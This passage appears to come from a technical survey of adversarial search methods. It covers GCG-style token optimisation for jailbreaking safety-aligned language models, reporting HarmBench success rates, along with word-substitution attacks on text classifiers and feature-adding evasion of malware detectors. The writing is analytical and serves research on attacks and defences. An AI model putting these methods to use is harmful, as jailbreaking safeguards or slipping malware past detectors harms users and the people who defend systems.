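Gradient guidance matters most when improvements are rare. Doubling the share $q$ of improving candidates from 0.5% to 1% raises the chance of an improvement only from 92% to 99%, but doubling it from 0.01% to 0.02% almost doubles the number of improving steps. Doubling a small $q$ has nearly the effect of doubling the batch, so a gradient that does this saves about 512 forward passes per step.

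When improvements are common, a batch of 512 is larger than necessary. *Talking Nonsense* (2024), which uses GCG to study how language models process meaningless text, takes 1,000 steps with 256 candidates each, as in the last column. This search and the one with batches of 512 both evaluate 256,000 candidates in total, but at $q$ = 1% the one with smaller batches makes almost twice as many improving steps. Each improvement tends to be smaller, because the program picks the best of fewer candidates.

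The formula accounts for the number of improvements but not their size. In the feature-visualization experiments of Cardoso and colleagues, the largest gains came from tokens near the top of the gradient's ranking. A good ranking can therefore speed up the search even when almost every batch contains some improvement.

The share $q$ also changes during a run. Zou and colleagues observed that GCG quickly reached a low loss and then improved only gradually. We would expect this slowdown if improving swaps became rarer, but smaller gains per step would also produce it.

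### More reliable gradients

Several later methods keep the exact checks and are designed to put more good swaps on the shortlist. The settings below for ARCA, MAC and GASLITE are the ones Ben-Tov and Sharif used in their comparison.

Averaging gradients from several points can reduce the error on long steps. In the three-token example, the slopes at $a$, $b$ and $c$ are −1, −0.2 and +1.4, which average 0.07. The estimated change in loss from replacing $a$ is then +0.07 for $b$ and +0.2 for $c$. This correctly ranks $b$ ahead of $c$ but wrongly predicts that $b$ raises the loss. The wrong sign does no harm if $b$ is on the shortlist, because the program then computes the true loss for $b$.

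ARCA averages the gradient over 32 samples. GASLITE, an attack on search systems, averages over 10 and uses the same averaged gradient for seven consecutive flips, evaluating 256 candidates for each. By the seventh flip, the input may differ in up to six positions from the one used to compute the gradient, so the estimates may be worse. Checking the candidates exactly keeps these errors from accumulating unnoticed.

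MAC instead reuses gradients from earlier steps, a technique called momentum. It ranks tokens by a running sum such as

$$m_t = g_t + 0.6\, m_{t-1}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$. The previous gradient counts 60% as much as the current one and the gradient before that 36%. Features of the gradient that persist from step to step add up, while those that keep changing sign partly cancel. This takes no extra passes through the model. The older gradients belong to inputs that the search has left, but each step changes only one token, so most of the input stays the same. MAC ranked slightly above GCG in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, though the difference was not statistically significant.

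When one trigger has to work in several texts, Zou and colleagues combine the texts' gradients, as Wallace and colleagues did, but first limit each gradient's length so that one very large gradient can't determine the whole shortlist. They also start with a single text and add another only once the trigger works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than optimising for all the texts from the start.

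### Changing the backward pass

Li, Guo and colleagues, in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (2024), change how the program computes the gradient. A language model consists of blocks that each compute a correction and add it to their input. If $z_m$ is the input to block $m$ and $R_m$ computes the correction, the output is

$$z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$$

The first term passes along a route called the skip connection. During the backward pass, Li and colleagues multiply the contribution of the correction by a factor $\gamma$:

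$$\frac{\partial z_{m+1}}{\partial z_m} \;\text{becomes}\; 1 + \gamma\, \frac{\partial R_m}{\partial z_m}$$

With $\gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary gradient. They use $\gamma = 0.5$. In one dimension, if the derivative of the correction is −0.6, this raises the block's derivative from $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ to $1 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. The forward passes that evaluate candidates stay the same, so the change affects only which swaps the program considers.

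On Llama-2, this raised the share of attempts in which the model output the exact target from 54% to 72%. Adding a second change, which uses the model's intermediate representations, raised it to 87%. When Li and colleagues reduced the contribution of the skip connections instead, the share fell to zero.

They explain the gain by a conflict between the two routes. In most blocks, the gradient through the skip connection partly opposes the gradient through the correction, so each weakens the other. To find out which route matters more, they changed one token of the input and recorded the values on both routes. They then ran the model on the original input and replaced the values on one route with the recorded ones. Replacing the values on the skip connections changed the loss much more than replacing those on the corrections.

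This experiment is weak evidence for the explanation. The skip connection carries the results of all earlier blocks, while the correction comes from only one block, so we expect the skip connection to matter more in almost any such network. The higher success rate is better evidence that the altered gradient produces a more useful shortlist, but it doesn't show why.

### Predicting the gradient

An approximate gradient that takes less compute might be enough to produce a useful shortlist. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replace GCG's backward pass with a linear formula that predicts the gradient at every position from one middle layer's values, which the forward pass already computes. They write that the prediction only has to place enough useful replacements among the top candidates.

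They ran both versions for 25 steps on HarmBench, a collection of requests that language models should refuse. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | True gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.4 | 50.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 17.2 | 19.4 |

All the differences are within the statistical uncertainty. Ciosek and colleagues also tested attacks that change the embeddings directly, taking one step along the gradient without checking any candidates. For these attacks, replacing the true gradient with a predicted one lowered the success rate on Qwen2.5-3B from 24.5% to 11.6%. The two kinds of attack differ in many ways, but the contrast is consistent with exact checks making up for errors in the gradient.

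The experiment doesn't show how much the predicted gradient contributes. Ciosek and colleagues' random baseline inserts random tokens without any search, and did much worse than the search wherever the search had any success. A better control would draw the shortlist at random and keep the exact checks. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, such a method with only 32 candidates per step did about as well as GCG, so GCG with a random shortlist might have succeeded about as often here.

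The prediction made the attack 1.5 to 3 times faster per input. This speedup is surprisingly large, because with 512 candidates per step the forward passes should take up nearly all the computation. It also excludes the work of fitting the formula, which for HarmBench took Ciosek and colleagues 16,640 examples, each with a true gradient. Attacking the 320 test inputs for 25 steps each would have needed only 8,000 true gradients. The method therefore saves backward passes only when an attacker runs many attacks on the same model with similar inputs and targets.

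### Using a small model as a filter

Most of the computation in GCG goes into checking candidates, so a faster search has to make fewer checks on the target model or use checks that take less computation. Probe sampling uses a much smaller language model to discard candidates before the target evaluates them. The small model computes the loss of every candidate in the batch, and both models compute the losses of a small random subset. The more closely the two models agree in ranking this subset, the fewer of the small model's best candidates are passed to the target.

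The filter can discard the best swap in the batch, especially when the small model is wrong about only a few candidates and none of them are in the random subset. But the program still compares the remaining candidates by their true loss.

### Tokens that change on the way to the model

Even an exact check can mislead the attacker if the tokens change when the target tokenizes the submitted text again, as happened with some of GBDA's samples. Suppose a swap in a 20-token input puts the token "play" directly before "ing", and the tokenizer has a single token for "playing". The model then receives 19 tokens, with every later token one place earlier, so the program has computed the loss for a different input from the one the model receives.

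Guo and colleagues found that 2% of tokens changed. At that rate, if tokens changed independently, about a third of 20-token triggers would have at least one changed token. The rate may well be higher for triggers made of unrelated tokens, because those tokens weren't chosen to fit together as words.

GCG therefore converts each candidate to text and back before evaluating it and discards any that change, as *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes. If every candidate in the batch changes, the program keeps them all. This lets the search continue, but it can leave the attacker with a token sequence that no text produces. After that, only swaps that repair the sequence pass the filter. If the fault lies between two neighbouring tokens, these are mostly swaps at those two positions, which account for about 51 of the 512 candidates.

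The filter also makes the batch smaller. If it removes half the candidates when improvements are rare, it roughly halves the chance of finding one. Another method in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison, QCG, re-tokenizes its candidates before evaluating them, so it computes the loss on the tokens that the model will receive.

### Local minima

Exact checks don't help when every available swap raises the loss. A method that accepts only improvements never finds a pair of swaps that each raise the loss from 0 to 1 but together lower it to −1.

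GCG, as Zou and colleagues published it, moves to the best candidate in the batch even if it is worse than the current input. In this example it makes one of the two swaps, which raises the loss from 0 to 1. At the next step it can undo that swap and return to 0 or make the other swap and reach −1, so it makes the other swap. With thousands of possible swaps, however, the least harmful one will often not belong to such a pair. The search can also move away from a good input and never return to it, so the program should store the best input found. For one set of experiments, Zou and colleagues used the input with the lowest loss instead of the last one.

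*Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) describes a stricter version of AutoPrompt that picks a position at random and rejects candidates that don't lower the loss. If GCG also rejected such candidates, its input and gradient would stay the same until a swap lowered the loss, so it would keep drawing from the same 5,120 swaps. After 10 steps without an improvement, it would have tested about 63% of them, and after 30 steps about 95%. Further steps would be almost useless, even if many swaps outside the shortlist would lower the loss.

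Other methods keep more than one input. QCG, for example, stores the 128 best triggers it has found, so a poor swap in one of them doesn't end the search. GASLITE makes several flips per step, which allows larger changes, but because it chooses them one at a time, it can still miss pairs of flips that work only together.

Evaluating the whole vocabulary at each position doesn't solve the problem either. In the exhaustive search with random targets, each input token controlled far less than one output token on average. That search goes through the positions once without revising earlier choices, so a better search might force longer targets. There may also be no input of the same length that produces them.

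## Search without gradients

Much of GCG's effectiveness comes from its exact checks of candidates, and a similar search with a random shortlist did about as well. An attacker who receives only scores can therefore search with checks alone. If a text has 20 words and each has 15 permitted substitutes, one swap can produce 300 different texts. The main methods differ in how many of these they evaluate and how many results they keep.

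### Greedy search and importance ranking

Full greedy search tries every permitted swap, keeps the one that gives the lowest attack loss, and repeats from the new text. It stops when the classifier misclassifies the text or no permitted swaps remain. Yoo and colleagues let each word change only once, so the search evaluates 300 texts for the first swap, 285 for the second, and 1,350 in total for five swaps. A longer text has more swaps to try at each step and often needs more steps, so the number of evaluations can grow with the square of the length.

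Importance ranking avoids most of these evaluations by fixing the order of the positions in advance:

1. Measure once how much each word matters to the classifier.
2. Try all substitutes for the most important word and keep the best.
3. Move on to the next word, and continue until the classifier errs or no words remain.

Five swaps now take 20 + 5 × 15 = 95 evaluations, and the total grows only in proportion to the length.

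Yoo and colleagues compared several measures of importance. Two measure how far the probability of the correct class falls when a word is masked or deleted. A third, PWWS, multiplies the effect of masking by the gain from the word's best substitute, so it must try every substitute before the first swap. A fourth is the length of the gradient at the word's embedding. As a control, Yoo and colleagues also changed words in random order. The table gives results on BERT with substitutes from HowNet, a database of word meanings, and no limit on queries.

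| Order of positions | Success, restaurant reviews | Queries | Words changed | Success, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy search | 93.2% | 3,668 | 2.5% | 78.6% |
| PWWS | 95.1% | 1,300 | 3.1% | 73.6% |
| Masking | 92.3% | 344 | 4.7% | 53.6% |
| Deletion | 91.9% | 364 | 5.1% | 53.6% |
| Gradient | 77.6% | 189 | 5.6% | 56.6% |
| Random order | 72.3% | 279 | 7.5% | 48.8% |

On restaurant reviews, masking nearly matched full greedy search with less than a tenth of the queries, but it changed almost twice as many words. On film reviews, which are much shorter, it fell 25 percentage points behind. A short text has few words to change, so a wasted swap probably hurts the attack more.

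PWWS is less useful than the table suggests. Across 15 combinations of model, dataset and source of substitutes, it used more queries than full greedy search in eight, and full greedy search had a success rate 2.5% higher on average. Even plain masking can use more queries than it saves. On sentence pairs with the strictest source of substitutes, it needed 22 queries per success, compared with 7 for full greedy search. This is because masking uses a query on every word before the first swap, and the rules permitted few swaps.

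The gradient did not reliably identify which words to change first. With HowNet substitutes on sentence pairs, ordering words by gradient succeeded in 68.4% of cases, compared with 82.6% for random order. Masking and deletion did at least as well as the gradient in 12 of the 15 combinations, so an attacker without gradients loses little at this stage.

Greedy Attack, the slower of the two attacks by Yang and colleagues, also ranks positions once. It masks each position in turn and picks the $k$ positions where masking is most likely to change the classifier's answer. It then tries every permitted symbol at each of them. (Two of the printed equations subtract this likelihood from one, which would pick the least important positions, but the pseudocode ranks them correctly.)

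The attack was especially effective against a network that read news items one character at a time and sorted them into four topics. Changing five characters, less than 2% of an average item, reduced the network's accuracy from 90% to no better than random guessing. An average item had about 279 characters and the alphabet had 69, so the attack took about 279 + 5 × 69 = 624 evaluations. Human readers were about as accurate on the altered items as on the originals, though changes such as "soldsers" for "soldiers" are easy to spot. A rival method that masked important characters without choosing replacements was the second most effective.

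Greedy Attack's results on words warrant more caution because the attack could substitute any of the 500 most frequent words, regardless of meaning. In one positive film review, it replaced "subtle" with "worst". Changing two words per review lowered the network's accuracy by 75%, and human accuracy on successfully attacked reviews fell by 10.5%.

Importance ranking fails when words are redundant. Suppose a classifier calls a review positive as long as it contains "superb" or "excellent". If the review contains both, masking either one alone changes nothing, so both rank at the bottom, even though replacing both would change the label.

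### Diminishing returns

Greedy search has a performance guarantee if a swap never becomes more useful because of other swaps. Let $F(S)$ be the largest fall in attack loss that the attacker can achieve by changing only positions in the set $S$. The function $F$ is submodular if, whenever $X$ is part of $Y$ and position $i$ is outside $Y$,

$$F(X \cup \{i\}) - F(X) \;\ge\; F(Y \cup \{i\}) - F(Y)$$

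Returns diminish as more positions are changed. A change that lowers the loss by 0.5 when made first may lower it by only 0.2 when made after three others, but never by more than 0.5.

Lei and colleagues apply a known result for such functions, which follows from a short argument. Suppose the best choice of $m$ positions achieves a fall of $F^*$, and greedy search has reached $F(S)$ so far. Adding all $m$ of the best positions would close the gap between the two. With diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of them alone sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one closes $1/m$ of it. Greedy search picks the position with the largest gain, which leaves at most $1 - 1/m$ of the gap. After $m$ steps,

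$$F(S) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{m}\right)^m\right) F^* \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) F^* \approx 0.63\, F^*$$

For five changes the share is at least 67%.

The guarantee covers how much the loss falls, not whether the attack succeeds. In the earlier margin-loss example, the review starts with a loss of 3.5 and a safety margin of 1. If the best attack reduces the loss to zero, greedy search is guaranteed only to reduce it to about 1.3. At that loss, the correct class still leads by 0.3, so the classifier gives the right answer.

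Lei and colleagues claim submodularity for two simplified networks. One is a convolutional network in which each filter scores every window of a few words and passes on only its highest score, and the output is a weighted sum of these maxima. Once one substitute has raised a filter's maximum, a substitute in another window adds less, which tends to produce diminishing returns. Their theorem requires windows that don't overlap, no negative output weights and no final softmax, and it considers only substitutes that don't lower any filter's score.

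These conditions are enough if each window is a single word and each word has a single substitute, but the result can fail for longer windows. Suppose a filter's highest-scoring window scores 5, and another window scores 0 but contains two words whose substitutes each add 4. Changing either word alone raises that window's score only to 4, so the maximum stays at 5, but changing both raises the maximum to 8.

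The result can also fail when a word has more than one substitute, even with one-word windows. Suppose filters A, B and C have equal weights and start at 0. The first word has two substitutes, one that raises A and B to 1 and one that raises C to 1. The second word's only substitute raises A to 1, and the third word's only substitute raises B to 1.

| Words the attacker may change | Highest possible sum |
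|---|---|
| First | 2 |
| First and second | 2 |
| First and third | 2 |
| All three | 3 |

Letting an attacker change the third word adds nothing to $F$ if the attacker can otherwise change only the first, but it adds 1 if the attacker can also change the second. The returns increase, so $F$ is not submodular. The printed proof wrongly replaces a difference between two maxima with a maximum of differences, and it also treats longer windows as single words. If each window is one word, a greedy search that picks the word and its substitute together still achieves at least half of the best possible gain, by a standard result for greedy choices with one option per group.

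The other network is recurrent, reading one word at a time and carrying a single number forward. Several substitutes per word cause no problem here, because the one that raises this number most is always best. But the theorem requires positive weights and an activation function that never decreases and never curves upward. Common activation functions meet this condition only over part of their range. The theorem also doesn't cover the recurrent network that Lei and colleagues attacked, which had 512 hidden units rather than one.

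### Swaps that work only together

The review with "superb" and "excellent" shows how the guarantee fails. Suppose swap B replaces "superb" and swap C replaces "excellent". Neither lowers the loss on its own, but together they lower it by 1. Swap A, somewhere else in the text, lowers it by 0.2. With two swaps allowed, greedy search makes A first, and then neither B nor C lowers the loss any further. The total reduction is 0.2, when making B and C would have given 1.

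Many problems probably lie between this case and full submodularity. *AdvCat* (2022), a paper on classifiers with categorical inputs, shows that the attack is weakly submodular if the classifier is sufficiently smooth. This means that the gains from adding each of several positions separately sum to at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the gain from adding them all together. In the argument above, each greedy step then closes at least $\gamma/m$ of the gap instead of $1/m$, and the guarantee becomes $1 - e^{-\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0.5$ this is 39%. For B and C, $\gamma$ is zero, so the guarantee is also zero.

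An attacker can find such pairs by testing swaps jointly. Lei and colleagues pick the five words with the largest gradients and run the classifier on every combination of their substitutes. With 15 substitutes per word, this would take $16^5$, or about a million, evaluations. Their search took a fifth to a third as long as greedy search that changes one word at a time, so the rules on meaning and grammar must have left far fewer combinations. Two substitutes per word, for example, would give 243.

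Joint search succeeded more often against a convolutional network when it could change up to 20% of the words: 45.4% compared with 28.4% on news, 45.3% with 24.9% on emails and 55.9% with 45.0% on restaurant reviews. The network switched off 5% of its units at random during each evaluation, and Lei and colleagues suggest that changing five words at once made the effect easier to distinguish from this noise. The gains may therefore not come from pairs like B and C.

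Another version of greedy search can undo earlier changes that no longer help. *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes a search that tests each possible new change together with every subset of the changes made so far. But the number of subsets doubles with every change. In the 20-word text, the first change takes 300 evaluations, the sixth takes 7,200 (15 remaining words × 15 substitutes × 32 subsets) and the eleventh takes about 154,000.

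Bao and colleagues propose a cheaper method called FEAT. It uses the gradient to pick the most sensitive features and then treats each as an arm of a slot machine with unknown average winnings. The reward for changing a feature is the highest score of any wrong class, minus the original score of the correct class, plus 1. At each round $t$, FEAT changes the feature with the highest value of

$$\bar\mu_l + \sqrt{\frac{\alpha\, \bar\sigma_l^2 \log t}{t_l}} + \frac{\log t}{t_l}$$

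where $\bar\mu_l$ and $\bar\sigma_l^2$ are the mean and variance of the rewards from feature $l$, $t_l$ is the number of times the search has picked it, and $\alpha$ controls how much the search explores. After ten rounds, the last term is 2.3 for a feature picked once and 0.46 for one picked five times, so neglected features get another chance.

Bao and colleagues report that FEAT took a tenth to a third as much computation as earlier methods and changed fewer features. The standard theory assumes that each arm's rewards keep the same distribution, but here every change to the input alters the value of the others. FEAT therefore recomputes the gradient and restarts the slot-machine search after a number of rounds equal to a third of the number of permitted changes. They concede that they have no proof that the rewards are stable enough between restarts.

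*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) compared two ways of searching for changes to an image: greedy search, which only adds changes, and a local search that alternates between adding and removing them. Local search achieved slightly better values of the attack objective on a set of small colour photographs.

### Beam search

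Beam search keeps the best $b$ texts at each step and tries every permitted swap on each. With $b = 8$, the first step takes 300 evaluations because there is only one text to extend. The next four steps take 8 × 15 × (19 + 18 + 17 + 16) = 8,400, so five swaps take 8,700 evaluations, compared with 1,350 for greedy search.

A wider beam keeps swaps that aren't yet the best. In the example with A, B and C, a beam of two could keep the text with A and the text with B, then find B and C together at the next step. But if eight unrelated swaps each lowered the loss by 0.1, they would fill a beam of eight, and the search would discard B before trying C.

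In tests by Yoo and colleagues, beam search with a width of eight had a higher success rate than greedy search, by about two percentage points on average and 6.4 at most. It used 1.6 to 6.8 times as many queries. The ratio stayed below eight because both methods share the same first step and many attacks on short texts ended early.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on language classifiers may be approximately submodular. The small gain from a wider beam is consistent with this, but the gain would also be small if greedy and beam search missed the same combinations. On restaurant reviews, with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, particle swarm optimisation succeeded on 74.9% of texts, beam search on 67.3% and greedy search on 63.2%. Greedy search therefore missed an existing solution for at least 11.7% of these texts.

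BEAST builds a new string from left to right instead of altering an existing text. In the version that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, it works as follows:

1. Sample 15 possible next tokens for each string in the beam, using the target model's own probabilities.
2. Compute the attack loss for each extended string.
3. Keep the 15 strings with the lowest loss, and repeat until they are long enough.

A full beam produces 225 candidates per token, so a 20-token string takes about 4,300 evaluations, less than 2% of the 256,000 in a standard GCG run. A related method, AdvDecoding, uses a second language model to suggest tokens. It keeps 96 strings with ten extensions each, for 960 candidates per token. Because the suggested tokens are probable continuations, the resulting strings tend to read more like ordinary text.

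Both methods lower the loss quickly and then stop improving. They choose early tokens before the rest of the string exists and never revise them. They also miss useful tokens to which the language model assigns low probability. ADAPT can revise early choices because it swaps tokens in the finished prompts.

### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

A genetic algorithm improves a population of texts by combining them. Yoo and colleagues tested a version of the one that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, with 60 texts and at most 20 generations:

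1. Make 60 copies of the original. In each, pick a random word and replace it with its best substitute.
2. Score every text, and stop if the best one fools the classifier. Otherwise copy it unchanged into the next generation.
3. Select two parents for each of the other 59 places, with probabilities proportional to their scores.
4. Create a child that takes each word from one parent or the other. This step is crossover.
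5. Mutate the child by picking a random word and replacing it with its best substitute.

Testing substitutes in the 20-word text takes about 59 × 15 = 885 evaluations per generation. Selection can also be weak. Each text's score is 1 minus the probability of the correct class. If all 60 scores lie between 0.40 and 0.45, the best text is only an eighth more likely than the worst to become a parent.

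Particle swarm optimisation comes from continuous problems, where a swarm of points moves towards the best places found so far. In Zang and colleagues' 2020 version for text, each member of the swarm is a text, and it moves towards a good text by copying words from it. At each iteration, the program generates every text that is one swap away from a member and picks one at random. It then crosses that text with the best one this member has found and the best one any member has found. With 60 members and 300 one-swap texts for each, this can take 18,000 evaluations per iteration.

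The table gives success rates on BERT with WordNet synonyms, with average queries in brackets.

| Method | Restaurant reviews | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 8 | 67.3% (9,674) | 65.8% (303) | 52.6% (49) |
| Genetic algorithm | 62.1% (8,257) | 65.6% (1,063) | 52.2% (250) |
| Particle swarm | 74.9% (28,971) | 65.4% (2,078) | 51.9% (975) |

The genetic algorithm used more queries than the beam in 11 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and substitutes, and had a higher success rate in only one. The particle swarm's success rate was on average 1.2 percentage points higher than the beam's, but it needed 6.3 times as many queries, even leaving out one extreme case. Almost all of the gain in success rate came from restaurant reviews, and on the shorter texts it averaged about 0.1 points.

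These figures come from new implementations. In the original programs, crossover could produce texts that broke the attack's rules on meaning and grammar. Yoo and colleagues check every child against these rules and retry a failed crossover up to 20 times, then use one of the parents instead if none succeeds. The original success rates may therefore include texts that would fail this check.

Crossover can make rapid progress when the effects of swaps are additive. Suppose two parents each have four useful swaps, all at different positions, and each swap lowers the loss by 1. A child inherits four of the eight on average, but among 59 children, there is an 88% chance that at least one inherits seven or more. That child would have at least three more useful swaps than either parent after one generation.

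But greedy search also does well when the effects of swaps add up, because it can pick the best swaps one at a time. When swaps depend on each other, crossover often separates those that work together. If one parent has both B and C and the other has neither, a child inherits both only a quarter of the time.

Crossover is therefore most likely to beat greedy search when some words work only as a group and the effects of different groups add up. It must also pass on each group intact, for example by copying whole phrases instead of single words. Crossover may also help by undoing swaps, since a child can inherit the original word from one parent. This may explain the swarm's success on long reviews, though Yoo and colleagues did not test it.

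### Random mutation

The simplest search changes the text at random and keeps the changes that help. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested three versions on triggers of 20 tokens. RAL, the method with a random shortlist, evaluates 32 random single-token swaps per step. QCG, which keeps a pool of triggers, evaluates 1,024. Random Search evaluates 128 changes, each replacing a block of neighbouring tokens.

As with GCG, smaller batches allow more improvements, but each one is smaller. If 1% of swaps lower the loss, RAL makes about 2,200 improvements in 256,000 evaluations, while QCG can make at most 250 in succession.

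Random Search starts with blocks of four tokens and shortens them as it progresses. Large changes make sense early, when there are few useful tokens to lose. Suppose a random token has a 1% chance of being useful at a given position. If no position holds a useful token yet, a random block of four has a 3.9% chance of containing at least one, compared with 1% for a single swap. If all four positions already hold useful tokens, a new random block has only a 1 in 100 million chance of keeping them all useful.

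A block change can also find pairs of tokens that work only together, provided many such pairs exist. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about a billion ways to fill two neighbouring positions, so random search has almost no chance of finding one particular pair.

Random Search discards the whole trigger and starts again after 50 steps without improvement. If each start has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of five starts succeeds 83% of the time. But a search may stop improving while better swaps remain. Fifty steps with 128 single-token changes each test at most 6,400 of about 640,000 possible swaps. Even if 300 of the possible swaps would lower the loss, the search would miss all of them about 5% of the time.

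QCG keeps a pool of triggers. A new trigger can enter if it is better than the worst one in the pool, even if it is worse than the best, so the search can continue from it if the best trigger stops improving. A pool is less useful when it fills with small variants of the same trigger. ADAPT's separate groups are meant to prevent this.

### When to accept a worse step

Some searches go further and occasionally make a swap that raises the loss. A common rule, the Metropolis rule, accepts a rise of $\Delta L$ with probability

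$$e^{-\Delta L / T}$$

where a higher temperature $T$ makes worse steps more likely. Consider again a pair of swaps that each raise the loss from 0 to 1 but together lower it to −1. At $T = 1$, the search accepts the first swap 37% of the time when it comes up, but at $T = 0.1$ it does so only about once in 22,000 tries.

Accepting the first swap helps only if the search then finds the second. In the 20-word text, one of the 285 possible swaps of the other words is the right one, so the search has a fair chance of finding it. In a 20-token trigger with a vocabulary of 32,000, it is one of about 608,000. There are also about 32,000 ways to replace the harmful token again, and many of them may lower the loss. The search will therefore usually replace that token before it finds the second swap, unless many different second swaps would work.

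Accepting a worse step is most useful when the search no longer finds improvements, the step raises the loss only slightly, and many paths lead from the new input to a lower loss. While improvements are still common, accepting a worse step mainly wastes evaluations. For swaps B and C, accepting ties is enough, because B alone leaves the loss unchanged.

The evidence from text attacks is thin. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues claimed that a search based on Metropolis–Hastings sampling, which can accept worse steps, outperformed the genetic algorithm of Alzantot and colleagues. Yoo and colleagues object that this search did not have to preserve the meaning of the text, while the genetic algorithm did. They left the Metropolis–Hastings search out of their own comparison because they could not replicate its results.

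## Malware features and tabular data

Malware detectors often describe a program by a list of yes-or-no features, so an attacker can change each feature in only one way. Database records mix numbers with categories, and some categorical fields have only a handful of values. The attacker may therefore have far fewer changes to consider than with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, where most swaps have to go untested. But many combinations of changes don't correspond to any real program or record. The model may also be an ensemble of decision trees, which has no useful gradient.

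### Adding binary features one at a time

Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, attacked neural networks they had trained on DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. Each app is a vector of 545,333 zeros and ones, which record, for example, the permissions it requests. An average malicious app has 62 ones. The attacker can change up to 20 zeros to ones, but only in a permitted set of features. The attacker cannot change ones to zeros, because removing a feature could break the app.

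The attack repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's probability for "benign".
2. Among the permitted features that the app lacks, set the one with the largest derivative to 1.
3. Stop if the network now calls the app benign, if the app has 20 new features, or if no remaining derivative is positive.

The derivative in step 2 is the first-order estimate of the flip's effect. Every flip changes a feature by the same amount, so a feature can't rank high merely because the change is large, as a token can when its embedding is far from the current one.

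The attack misled the networks on 35% to 84% of the malware they had correctly detected, depending on the network. (The paper's text gives 50% as the lowest rate, but its results table has three lower ones.) On average it added 10.5 to 17.8 features. Two networks of the same design, with two layers of ten neurons each, had rates of 56% and 84% when trained with different shares of malware. The published version, *Adversarial examples for malware detection* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), reports a rate of 63%.

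In networks this small, an attacker could compute the exact effect of flipping a feature instead of estimating it. Each flip changes the input of the first layer by a known amount, so this takes about 40,000 multiplications in a network with two layers of 200 neurons. Testing all roughly 234,000 permitted features would take about 9.4 billion, which a graphics processor can do in well under a second.

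Grosse and colleagues also tried to protect the detector by training it on fewer features. When they kept only the kinds of features that the attacker could add, the share of malware that evaded detection rose from about 62% to as much as 99%, because the detector could no longer rely on any feature outside the attacker's control.

### Rounding a gradient step or flipping bits

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018) compared four attack methods on a detector with 22,761 binary features, which record the Windows functions a program calls. Again, the attacker may only add features. The methods raise the detector's loss, so the attack loss $L$ below is the negative of that loss.

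Two of the methods relax the features to values between 0 and 1 and take 50 steps, each of which moves every feature by $\epsilon = 0.02$ in the direction that lowers the attack loss:

$$x_j^{t+1} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(x_j^t - \epsilon \, \text{sgn}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j^t}\right)$$

dFGSM and rFGSM then round each feature to 0 or 1. In dFGSM, a feature becomes 1 if its value exceeds a fixed threshold. In rFGSM, each feature has its own random threshold, so a value of 0.4 becomes 1 with 40% probability. Both methods restore every feature of the original program and return the original if the rounded vector has a higher attack loss than the original.

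The other two methods stay on real binary vectors. A flip changes feature $j$ by $1 - 2x_j$, so the predicted fall in attack loss is

$$p_j = -(1 - 2x_j)\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}$$

At each step, BGA flips every feature for which

$$p_j \ge \frac{\lVert \nabla L \rVert_2}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of features. The right-hand side is the root mean square of the derivatives. BCA flips only the feature with the largest $p_j$. Both restore the original features after each step and return the best vector among those they have visited.

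Suppose a program lacks four features whose derivatives are −3, −1, −0.1 and +2, and that the signs never change. After 50 steps, the first three features have reached 1 and the fourth is still at 0, so dFGSM and rFGSM both add three features, including one with almost no effect. Their rounding rules can give different results only for features whose derivative changes sign during those steps. The threshold for BGA is 1.87, so its first step adds only the first feature, and BCA's first step does the same.

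The next table gives evasion rates, the percentage of malicious programs that a detector labels benign. Each row is a detector trained either on unaltered programs or on malware altered by one of the methods.

| Training of the detector | No attack | dFGSM | rFGSM | BGA | BCA | Grosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered programs | 8.1 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 41.7 | 99.7 |
| dFGSM | 6.4 | 6.4 | 21.1 | 7.3 | 27.4 | 99.2 |
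| rFGSM | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 35.0 |
| BGA | 7.6 | 39.6 | 17.8 | 7.6 | 10.9 | 68.4 |
| BCA | 7.6 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.8 | 7.9 | 98.6 |

On the undefended detector, all the methods except BCA did equally well, with rates near 100%. These rates are not comparable with the 63% on Android apps, because dFGSM, rFGSM and BGA can add any number of features. These methods differed only on the hardened detectors. The detector trained with dFGSM resisted that attack completely but missed 99.2% of the malware altered with Grosse and colleagues' method.

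BCA's poor result is puzzling because the method of Grosse and colleagues also adds one feature per step. In a two-class detector, the two methods rank features in the same order, since any rise in the probability of "benign" is an equal fall in that of "malicious". But the printed rule for BCA also ranks the features that the original program already has. If one of these comes first, BCA removes it, restores it and returns to the same vector, then repeats this at every later step. Al-Dujaili and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but one of their measurements fits it. Over all of training, random rounding produced about four times as many distinct malicious vectors as there were original programs, while BCA produced no more than the number of originals.

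### Records whose fields depend on one another

A phishing detector might use the length of a web address and the length of the host name inside it. An attacker who changes the two numbers independently can produce a host name of 30 characters in an address of 25. No such address can exist, but the model will still accept the record and may misclassify it.

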